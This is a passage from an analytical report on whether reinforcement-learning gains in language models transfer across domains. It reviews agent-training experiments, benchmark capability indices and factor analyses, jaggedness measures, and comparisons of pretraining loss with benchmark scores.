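The size of the conversational gap depends on which model judges the answers. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B, from the same developer as the model they trained. When they repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the maths-trained model scored 8.9% and the chat-trained model 21.9%. Chat training still led, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model.

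### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent works in steps, such as searching or running a command, and reads the result of each before taking the next. Training an agent can go wrong in more ways, because the model can learn the quirks of one environment along with the skill.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, written mostly by researchers at Fudan University and the company Meituan, describes training Qwen2.5 models in five text environments: an online shop, a search tool, a simulated household, a grid world and a crafting game. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the other four. The 3-billion-parameter model did about the same. For both models, the gain in the other environments was less than a tenth of the gain in the training environment.

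Transfer within an environment was excellent. After training only on the easy shopping tasks, the larger model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. It had trouble with a change of environment. Practice with the search tool raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because shopping also requires good queries, but practice in the grid world instead lowered it to 10.3%. The researchers found that the model had come to rely on the grid world's list of permitted actions at every step. The shop provides no such list, which may explain the drop.

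These results also show that training in more environments does not always make a model more general, since an extra environment can reduce transfer if it teaches a bad habit. A second environment usually did little damage to what the model had learned in the first, but a model trained in the crafting game and then in the grid world scored 23.0% in the shop, compared with 38.3% after the crafting game alone.

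Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, report better results with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They trained it on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. On 40 similar held-out tasks, the model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% (from 4 tasks to 11).

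None of the training tasks involved software engineering, yet the model improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which involves changing real code bases, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. It also gained between 3.5 and 9.6 points on three outside tests of tool use. The largest gain was on Toolathlon, which inspired the training tasks and shares some of their tools.

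On 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the model ran a formal test of its code in 37.5% of attempts before training and 73.3% afterwards. It also added fewer lines, 112 on average instead of 416. Testing code was not part of the reward, so the increase in testing looks like a general habit of checking one's work that carried over from spreadsheets to software.

But it is unclear where the habit came from. Before reinforcement learning, the model had imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another developer's model, and the researchers did not test the two stages separately. As with the students in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, the model may have learned some of Kimi's coding habits from examples of office work. The reward also gave some credit for using tools and finishing normally, which could by itself make a hesitant model complete more tasks. The experiment was run only once. The researchers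 also work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from evidence that such data improves models broadly.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on mathematical proofs and varied how they practised. A model that could decide what to study in a textbook gained 1.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information, and 2.3 points on CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied material. Models that practised with a fixed method of retrieving passages scored below the starting model on BrowseComp-Plus. The gains are small, but they suggest that maths training transfers to research tasks when it includes some research.

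### Why the estimates disagree

The next table shows the main results as gains in percentage points. The last column divides the gain in other domains by the gain in the trained domain.

| Experiment | Gain where trained | Gain elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, maths, Qwen-based model | 3.1 | −1.8 (code and knowledge) | −0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, maths, Llama model | 6.5 | 1.4 (code and knowledge) | 0.2 |
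| Huan and colleagues, maths, reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 20.8 (other reasoning) | 0.8 |
| Huan and colleagues, maths, reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 7.6 (little reasoning) | 0.3 |
| Huan and colleagues, maths, imitation | 22.1 | −24.5 (little reasoning) | −1.1 |
| Yin and colleagues, maths with a checker | 7.4 | 20.7 (code) | 2.8 |
| *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, one environment, 7B model | 41.5 | 3.4 (other environments) | 0.1 |
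| Mehta and colleagues, office tasks | 17.5 | 4.3 (software) | 0.2 |

The ratio of 2.8, which is too high to be the share of a skill that carries over, comes partly from comparing points on different tests and partly from the starting model. Qwen3-4B-Base had only been pretrained. Such a model may be able to write a program but still ramble, stop early or put the answer in the wrong place. Almost any reinforcement learning will correct this, which raises scores even in domains unrelated to the training.

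The high ratio of 0.8 in the table has a similar weakness. One of the four "other reasoning" tests was ACPBench, a planning test on which Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7%. All the trained versions scored between 65% and 69%, whether they learned by reinforcement or by imitation. It's unlikely that three different courses of maths training taught the same amount of planning. Without ACPBench, the average gain on the "other reasoning" tests falls from 20.8 points to 9.5, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to about 0.4.

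By contrast, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained could already reason and answer, so it had less of this easy improvement left, and its scores outside maths fell. When they repeated the maths run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had been less thoroughly trained to reason, scores outside maths rose by 1.4 points. They took this as confirming their result because maths was ahead of the rest by about 5 points in both runs. For a forecaster, though, the runs differ, because the first implies that other abilities shrink and the second implies that they grow.

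The Llama run also reverses the pattern across subjects. The model's score on MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5% after training only on maths, while its score on the Python exercises fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Maths problems cannot have taught it medicine, so it must have had the medical knowledge already and become better at using it, or at stating its answer in a form the test accepts.

Several results suggest that post-training releases skills a model already has rather than creating new ones. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise HumanEval to 83.5%, and that 5,000 brought no further gain. A model does not learn to program that quickly from general conversation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports the same reading with a broader experiment, which trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters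 on maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved readily when the models trained in other domains. This implies that reinforcement learning in one domain helps another mainly when the model has already learned the basics of the second domain in pretraining.

Yin and colleagues, however, found evidence that their gains were not just tidier answers. On MATH-500, the starting model made formatting mistakes on only 1.8% of problems and reasoning mistakes on 26.6%. Training reduced the reasoning mistakes to about 20%. They also gave the models up to 32 attempts at each contest problem. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should have caught up given enough attempts, but it was still behind at 32. Formatting does not explain this result, although more attempts might close the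 gap, and more reliable reasoning could itself be an existing skill that training released.

The distinction matters for the overstatement formula because release can happen only once. A model that has just learned to lay out its work improves in every domain, so measured transfer is high in a short experiment. Further gains have to come from learning something new, which may be much more specific to the training domain. The widening gap in the two-pass maths run is consistent with this, but overfitting to a fixed set of problems would also produce it.

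Researchers also disagree about which domains are far apart. Hu and colleagues count code as outside the training domain when they average a maths-trained model's results, but in their explanation they treat it as closely related to maths. To measure closeness, they had one model solve tasks from each domain and another label each reasoning step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains, on a scale where zero means identical. Maths and code differed by 0.18, maths and the knowledge subjects by 0.29, and code and the knowledge subjects by 0.69.

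This measure explains why training on maths might help with code, but not why training on code did not help with maths, because the distance is the same in both directions. It also leaves out the setting, which seems to matter most for agents. Shopping and moving around a grid are both simple tasks, but training on one ruined performance on the other because the controls worked differently. Office work and software engineering are further apart as occupations, but the tasks Mehta and colleagues used for both involve files, commands and long sequences of tool use.

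*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that selecting training problems by difficulty improved results within a domain but harmed transfer to others. Mixing all six of the study's domains worked better than the mixture that Hu and colleagues tried. Models trained on 92,000 examples from the six domains beat the leading open reinforcement-learning models by 7.3% and 7.8% on 17 tasks. Those tasks came from the same six domains, so the result is evidence for training on more domains, not for transfer to domains outside the training data.

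### Small models and short runs

All of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Yin and colleagues needed about three hours on eight graphics processors for each 4-billion-parameter run.

A short run mostly captures the early gains, while the model still has existing skills to draw out, so extrapolating from it can overestimate or underestimate transfer. Transfer shrank with more maths training in one experiment and recovered with more imitation training in another. Mehta and colleagues found that second and third passes through their 363 tasks made the model worse, which they took as a sign that it needed more varied tasks. A frontier developer can keep adding new tasks, and small experiments that repeat the same ones don't show what effect that would have.

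It is also unclear whether training carries over better in larger models. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same families and saw no sign that it does, but some of these models had different starting points, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The one experiment on a model above 100 billion parameters found broad gains, but nobody has repeated it with a smaller model on the same tasks to test whether size was the reason.

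Almost all the starting models also belong to the Qwen family, including the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If Qwen's pretraining data contain an unusual amount of maths or worked solutions, that could affect all the Qwen experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The Llama run improved greatly in medicine but got worse at code, which shows how much a different starting model can change the result.

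The experiments barely test the prediction by Amodei and Barnett's team that training across very many environments will produce general ability. The agent experiment at Fudan and Meituan used five environments. Mehta and colleagues covered 27 categories of task, all office work on a computer. Both sides of that argument would predict low transfer from a handful of environments.

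## Whether benchmark scores reflect one ability or several

Training experiments leave transfer uncertain, partly because they use small models. Published benchmark scores are another source of evidence, and they cover the largest commercial models too. If models that are good at maths are nearly always good at law and web browsing, one general ability may explain all three. An index dominated by maths and code would then be a fair guide to other skills.

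### How a capability index works

No model has taken every benchmark, and most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this with a relative of item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. They gave each model one number for its ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

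score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Models far above that point all score near 100% and models far below it all score near 0%, so the benchmark hardly separates the models within either group.

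A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as a model's ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

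The formula can also compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the easy one, so its ability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 50% on the hard one, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its ability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder than the easy one, and B is 20 points ahead of A.

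Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They did not use data on release dates or computing power.

Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of abilities and difficulties. Expected scores stay the same if 100 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses this method, therefore needs two fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on a mock version of the AIME maths contest and 1% on the much harder FrontierMath, while GPT-5 scored 87% and 25%.

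The index also depends on how many benchmarks each domain contributes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would double its weight, even though the questions stay the same. They think their own selection of benchmarks probably leans towards maths and reasoning. This is a reason to expect a high w (the share of targeted domains in the index) in the small model of overstatement.

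### The evidence for one ability

One number per model predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well. A formula using this number explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues' ability estimates also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for a single benchmark.

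Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's notes on the analysis swap these last two figures, but the difference is small either way.)

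The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most of what is left, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

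The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the remaining ones looked like noise. The second component gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as that of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

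The pattern is visible in individual scores too. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both had index values of about 133.6, but Claude scored 9% on the mock AIME and Llama 21%. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny programming model, solved 35% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, about as many as Llama 2-13B. Yet its index value was 21 points lower, a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Estimating the Qwen model's index value from its GSM8K score alone would therefore give a figure that is much too high.

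Claude models' relative weakness in maths seems to have faded. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently done better on software benchmarks than their overall index would suggest. They used to do worse in maths, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their overall values. Anthropic may have worked on a known weakness, but better general training could also have closed the gap.

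These comparisons use separate indices for maths and software. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, such indices can show that one developer's models are relatively strong in one domain. They can't show that a whole domain is improving faster than others, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether skill at paid work is a separate ability, using Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which includes four "economic" benchmarks that imitate professional tasks and tool use. Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variance that benchmarks share. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, one factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variance. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the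 rule Zhu had set in advance.

Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven. Their simple average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement reversed when Zhu used decision trees instead of linear methods, although the trees were less accurate overall. The three factors also improved predictions for the non-economic benchmarks, so the information that a single average misses is not specific to paid work.

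### Newer and bigger models

Scores on two benchmarks can be strongly correlated just because newer models tend to do better on both, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models the same way. Rankings are more likely to differ between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

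Researchers can remove the trend by estimating how much scores on each benchmark rise with release date and analysing only the remainder. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's larger sample, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points.

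This adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because of better training. The common factor remains, though. Among models of the same age, those that do unusually well on one benchmark still tend to do well on others.

Model size may explain much of what remains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor across a large set of open models was mostly a proxy for their number of parameters. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the data better and made more accurate predictions for benchmarks it had not used. Zhu reports that adjusting for size in this data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

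A larger AI model that is better at everything has a more general ability in the ordinary sense. In the small mathematical model, this improvement counts as general progress, g, so a common factor that comes from size gives no information about transfer, t.

If targeted training were making abilities less correlated, the common factor should have weakened once reasoning models arrived. Krakauer found a hint of this on four benchmarks, where the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. However, the second group contained only four models, and some of the tests were close to their ceilings by then, which leaves little variation for measuring correlations.

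### A model with four abilities

The strongest statistical case for several abilities comes from comparing models with people. If benchmarks measured only one ability, whoever scored higher on one would also score higher on all the others. But average people solve about 60% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, while highly educated people working outside their own field get 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below random guessing. Many AI models do poorly on ARC-AGI-2 and well on GPQA Diamond.

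In August 2026, one research group fitted an index with four abilities, treating nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the AI models. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of their abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, with an allowance for guessing. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. For three of the four abilities, they extended the best models' recent trend in a straight line to predict when the models would overtake each group of people.

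| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other abstract or visual puzzles | Near skilled generalists, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human group | Already passed |
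| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | Level with skilled generalists | Past committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown, as nobody has run these tests on them | None |

The group compared how well fits with one, three and four abilities predicted held-out scores. On a logarithmic measure of accuracy, the four-ability fit beat the one-ability fit by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, and the three-ability fit by 191. The data contain only about fifty human scores, so most of this improvement probably comes from differences among the AI models. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the one-ability fit, however, because it included puzzles that the group normally leaves out of such a fit.

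The details of the four-ability model are much less certain than its advantage over a single index. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, and the method must estimate four abilities from them. At first, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities, so the group had to add two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last.

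With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but six runs placed the human groups one way and four placed them another. Both versions fit the scores equally well. In the majority version, the best models have probably passed average people on abstract puzzles. In the minority version, they are still behind on those puzzles but are about to overtake every human group on agentic tasks. The forecast dates therefore shift by a few months to several years, depending on the run.

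Some of the human levels are also largely guesswork. The data include no scores for domain experts on ARC-AGI or the visual physics puzzles. Skilled generalists scored 98% on ARC-AGI, and the method assumes experts are at least as good. Committees of experts have scores only in maths, finance and law, so the mid-2027 forecast compares models with a group that nobody tested on long agentic tasks.

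The science result also supports only a narrow conclusion. On one test of hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43% and the best AI model scored 81%. But the method ranks every model since 2023 above the human groups, and the early ones were clearly not better scientists than people with doctorates. The researchers attribute the result to the wide range of facts models can recall.

The four-ability model also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The group tried a version in which each benchmark requires all its abilities at once, as in O-ring production, but the calculation never converged. A mixed version converged only under heavy restrictions and made worse predictions. The available scores therefore don't show how much a model's weakest ability limits it on real work.

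### Putting a number on jaggedness

Instead of looking for hidden abilities, Morris and colleagues propose choosing a list of tasks in advance and measuring how unevenly a model performs on them compared with people. The list could cover mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as writing, or the tasks people actually use models for. For task i, the model's standing is:

z_i = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

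They limit z_i to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result does not dominate. The list of z-values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-value. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of zero.

The paper compares two Google models on two tasks as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.2 of the 15 questions right on AIME 2025, where human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-value in maths is 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, compared with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives a z-value of −1.02. The J for this profile is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, scored higher on both tasks, with z-values of 2.29 in maths and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, and its profile was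 smoother, with a J of 0.91.

These illustrative numbers show how the choice of tests can make a model look smoother. The highest possible AIME score is 15, so the maths value can never exceed 2.50. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, however far apart its real abilities were. As models approach the ceiling in maths, J falls whenever they improve at puzzles, even if their maths is improving faster. The limit of 3 has a similar effect, because it hides the extreme peaks that matter most for safety.

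The human comparison groups differ too. AIME contestants are unusually good at maths, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. Compared with ordinary adults, both Gemini models would have a much higher peak in maths. A falling J is therefore good evidence of a smoother profile only if scores aren't already near the tests' maximum and the comparison group stays the same.

### What a common factor leaves open

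Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own training, but developers train all of the abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

Correlations between benchmark scores cannot show whether the scores reflect one ability or several. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common, so that training on one never helps with another, and every developer trains on all ten. Developers who spend more score higher on everything. If spending accounts for 80% of the variance in each score, and unrelated causes account for the rest, any two benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.8. The first principal component will then hold (1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10, or 82%,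 of the variance, which looks like the effect of a strong general ability even though no training transfers between skills.

If we add an eleventh skill that nobody trains or measures, then with the small model's starting values and no transfer, the index of the ten trained skills would rise by 15 points a year and the eleventh skill by only 5. A forecaster could confirm every year that the index predicts all ten benchmarks well and still be badly wrong about the eleventh skill.

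Missing benchmarks make this mistake harder to notice. Zhu left out APEX-Agents because too few models had scores on it, and kept MMMU-Pro, the only listed test that involved images, out of the main analysis for a similar reason. Both decisions were sensible, but they removed tests whose scores might have followed a different pattern from the rest. Zhu also did not hold out all four economic benchmarks together. Each prediction could use scores from the other three, so the result doesn't establish that academic tests alone can predict performance on paid work.

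Even with a complete table, factor analysis would miss some weaknesses. The ADeLe Team, which develops a rival evaluation method, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which models differ. If none of the models can store long-term memories, memory explains no differences between their scores and does not appear as a factor. The same is true of an ability that all of them have. This is less of a problem in psychology, because people's abilities have a fairly stable structure, while AI models change every few months.

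The team's alternative is to define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a question requires. The method then predicts whether a model will solve the question by comparing these ratings with the model's record. For OpenAI's o1, it gave a question the model solved a higher chance of success than one it failed about 81% of the time on unfamiliar benchmarks and 85% on familiar ones. The models tested are now old, and a list of 18 abilities can also have gaps. The advantage of defining the abilities in advance is that one that every model lacks would still appear in the profile as a low score.

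Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. Developers' purchases of specialised training environments, which Patel cited, also support the contingent world but are also inconclusive.

A better test would be a new benchmark of an unusual task that no developer has trained on. Its scores should follow the general index closely if benchmarks reflect one general ability, and lag behind it if they reflect several abilities that developers train separately. Outsiders can't easily build one because they don't know what is in the training data. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention than those on which they do as well as expected, which creates a selection bias.

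## What reinforcement learning added to frontier models

General progress and targeted training both raise benchmark scores, so the scores alone can't be used to tell their effects apart. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that partly separate the two for commercial models. Each company measured how well its models predict text after pretraining, so the figures exclude the effect of reinforcement learning.

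### Pretraining loss

Researchers call this measurement pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and a program looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The program does this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

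loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A probability of 0.5 for "chocolate" adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls on developers to adopt perplexity as a shared standard. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, and that most other techniques harness that intelligence. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If both models divide the text into the same tokens, a compression program would need about 16% less space using Astra's predictions than using GPT-4o's.

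Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Models with equal loss were about equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, so if one ends up far more capable, most of the difference should come from later training or from how people run the model.

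### Models with the same loss

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced the figures in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
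| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units. Only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable, so it means nothing that Claude's losses look much lower than OpenAI's.

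GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's public scale. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released without training it to reason at length, gives a rough idea of how much scores rose with better pretraining at the time. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between o3 and GPT-4o would account for less than one point of o3's lead, leaving more than 21 points for everything after pretraining.

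Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, without any visible change in loss. Most of the gain, 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

The last pair in the table is not one of Kaplan's examples. Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher than the August internal model at nearly the same loss, a much smaller difference than in the older pairs. The internal model may be an earlier version of Fable 5.2, so the pair is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning adds in 2026.

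Kaplan picked his pairs to argue against OpenAI's proposal to limit models by their loss, so they are cases where ability differs despite equal loss, not a random sample. Equal loss also means only that two models predict one test text equally well on average. If the pretrained model behind o3 knew more science than GPT-4o but was no better at predicting OpenAI's code, pretraining would explain part of the 22-point gap. Post-training also includes learning from example answers, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the rest. Even so, these effects would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

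### Whether the gain was general

A higher index score shows general progress only if the index covers much more than the targeted domains. Anthropic used Epoch AI's method and added its own benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, notes on the system card (a published safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

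*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on values read off a chart, because Anthropic's system cards gave the results only in that form. Without a list of the internal benchmarks, outsiders can't calculate what share of them test maths and code. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has an obvious reason to build many software tests, but outsiders can only suspect that it has.

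Epoch AI's public index gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 a score of 147.1 (90% confidence interval 145.3 to 148.5). Anthropic's figure for o1 is almost the same, and its figure of 149 for o3 is slightly above Epoch AI's interval. The large gains in the table are therefore not a product of Anthropic's private tests. But the public index probably leans towards maths and reasoning too, and the two versions of the index share much of their data, so their agreement doesn't establish that the gains were general.

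In the small model from earlier, the same rise in the index is consistent with very different gains outside the targeted domains. Suppose that targeted domains make up 80% of the index and that reinforcement learning produced the entire 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. If transfer is 0.3, targeted domains gained about 26 points and the others about 8. If transfer is 0.8, the gains were about 23 and 18. A forecaster interested in neglected kinds of work would reach very different conclusions in the two cases.

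Some evidence points towards the lower figure. WeirdML, the benchmark that showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that the lack of acceleration may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from that training did not carry over even to an unusual kind of programming. Other explanations are possible, and one benchmark is weak evidence.

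METR's tests from November 2026 also found models weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure how good models are at judgement, not how much reinforcement learning improved it, since a model could have improved a great deal and still be bad at it. Measuring the improvement would require running the same tests on an equal-loss pair, such as GPT-4o and o3.

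### The effect of thinking time

The OpenAI pairs also differ in that GPT-4o starts its answer almost immediately, while o1 and o3 first write a long chain of reasoning. The 22-point gap therefore reflects both a change in training and a change in how much computing power the model uses for each answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer and chains of reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

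More thinking time can have a large effect without further training. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on the AIME maths contest rises from roughly 20% to 80% when the model uses 100 times as much computing power per answer. But this also depends on reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to use the time to check its work and try another approach when one fails. Much of the benefit comes from combining the training with the extra time, so there is no unique way to divide it between them.

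Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a research note of 5 December by METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. They hypothesize that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. They treat this skill as a separate source of progress and suggest that improving it can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves.

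Using time well helps more with some tasks, such as writing a proof, than with others, such as recalling a date. In the Qwen experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on maths helped much more with other reasoning tasks than with tasks that need little reasoning. An index full of hard reasoning problems would therefore overstate the benefit for tasks that need little reasoning, even if developers had not targeted any of the subjects in the index.

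### Faster progress in pretraining since early 2026

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, in late 2025. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as an exception.

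*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This calculation excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with even lower loss. The estimate depends on how one draws the trend, and Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

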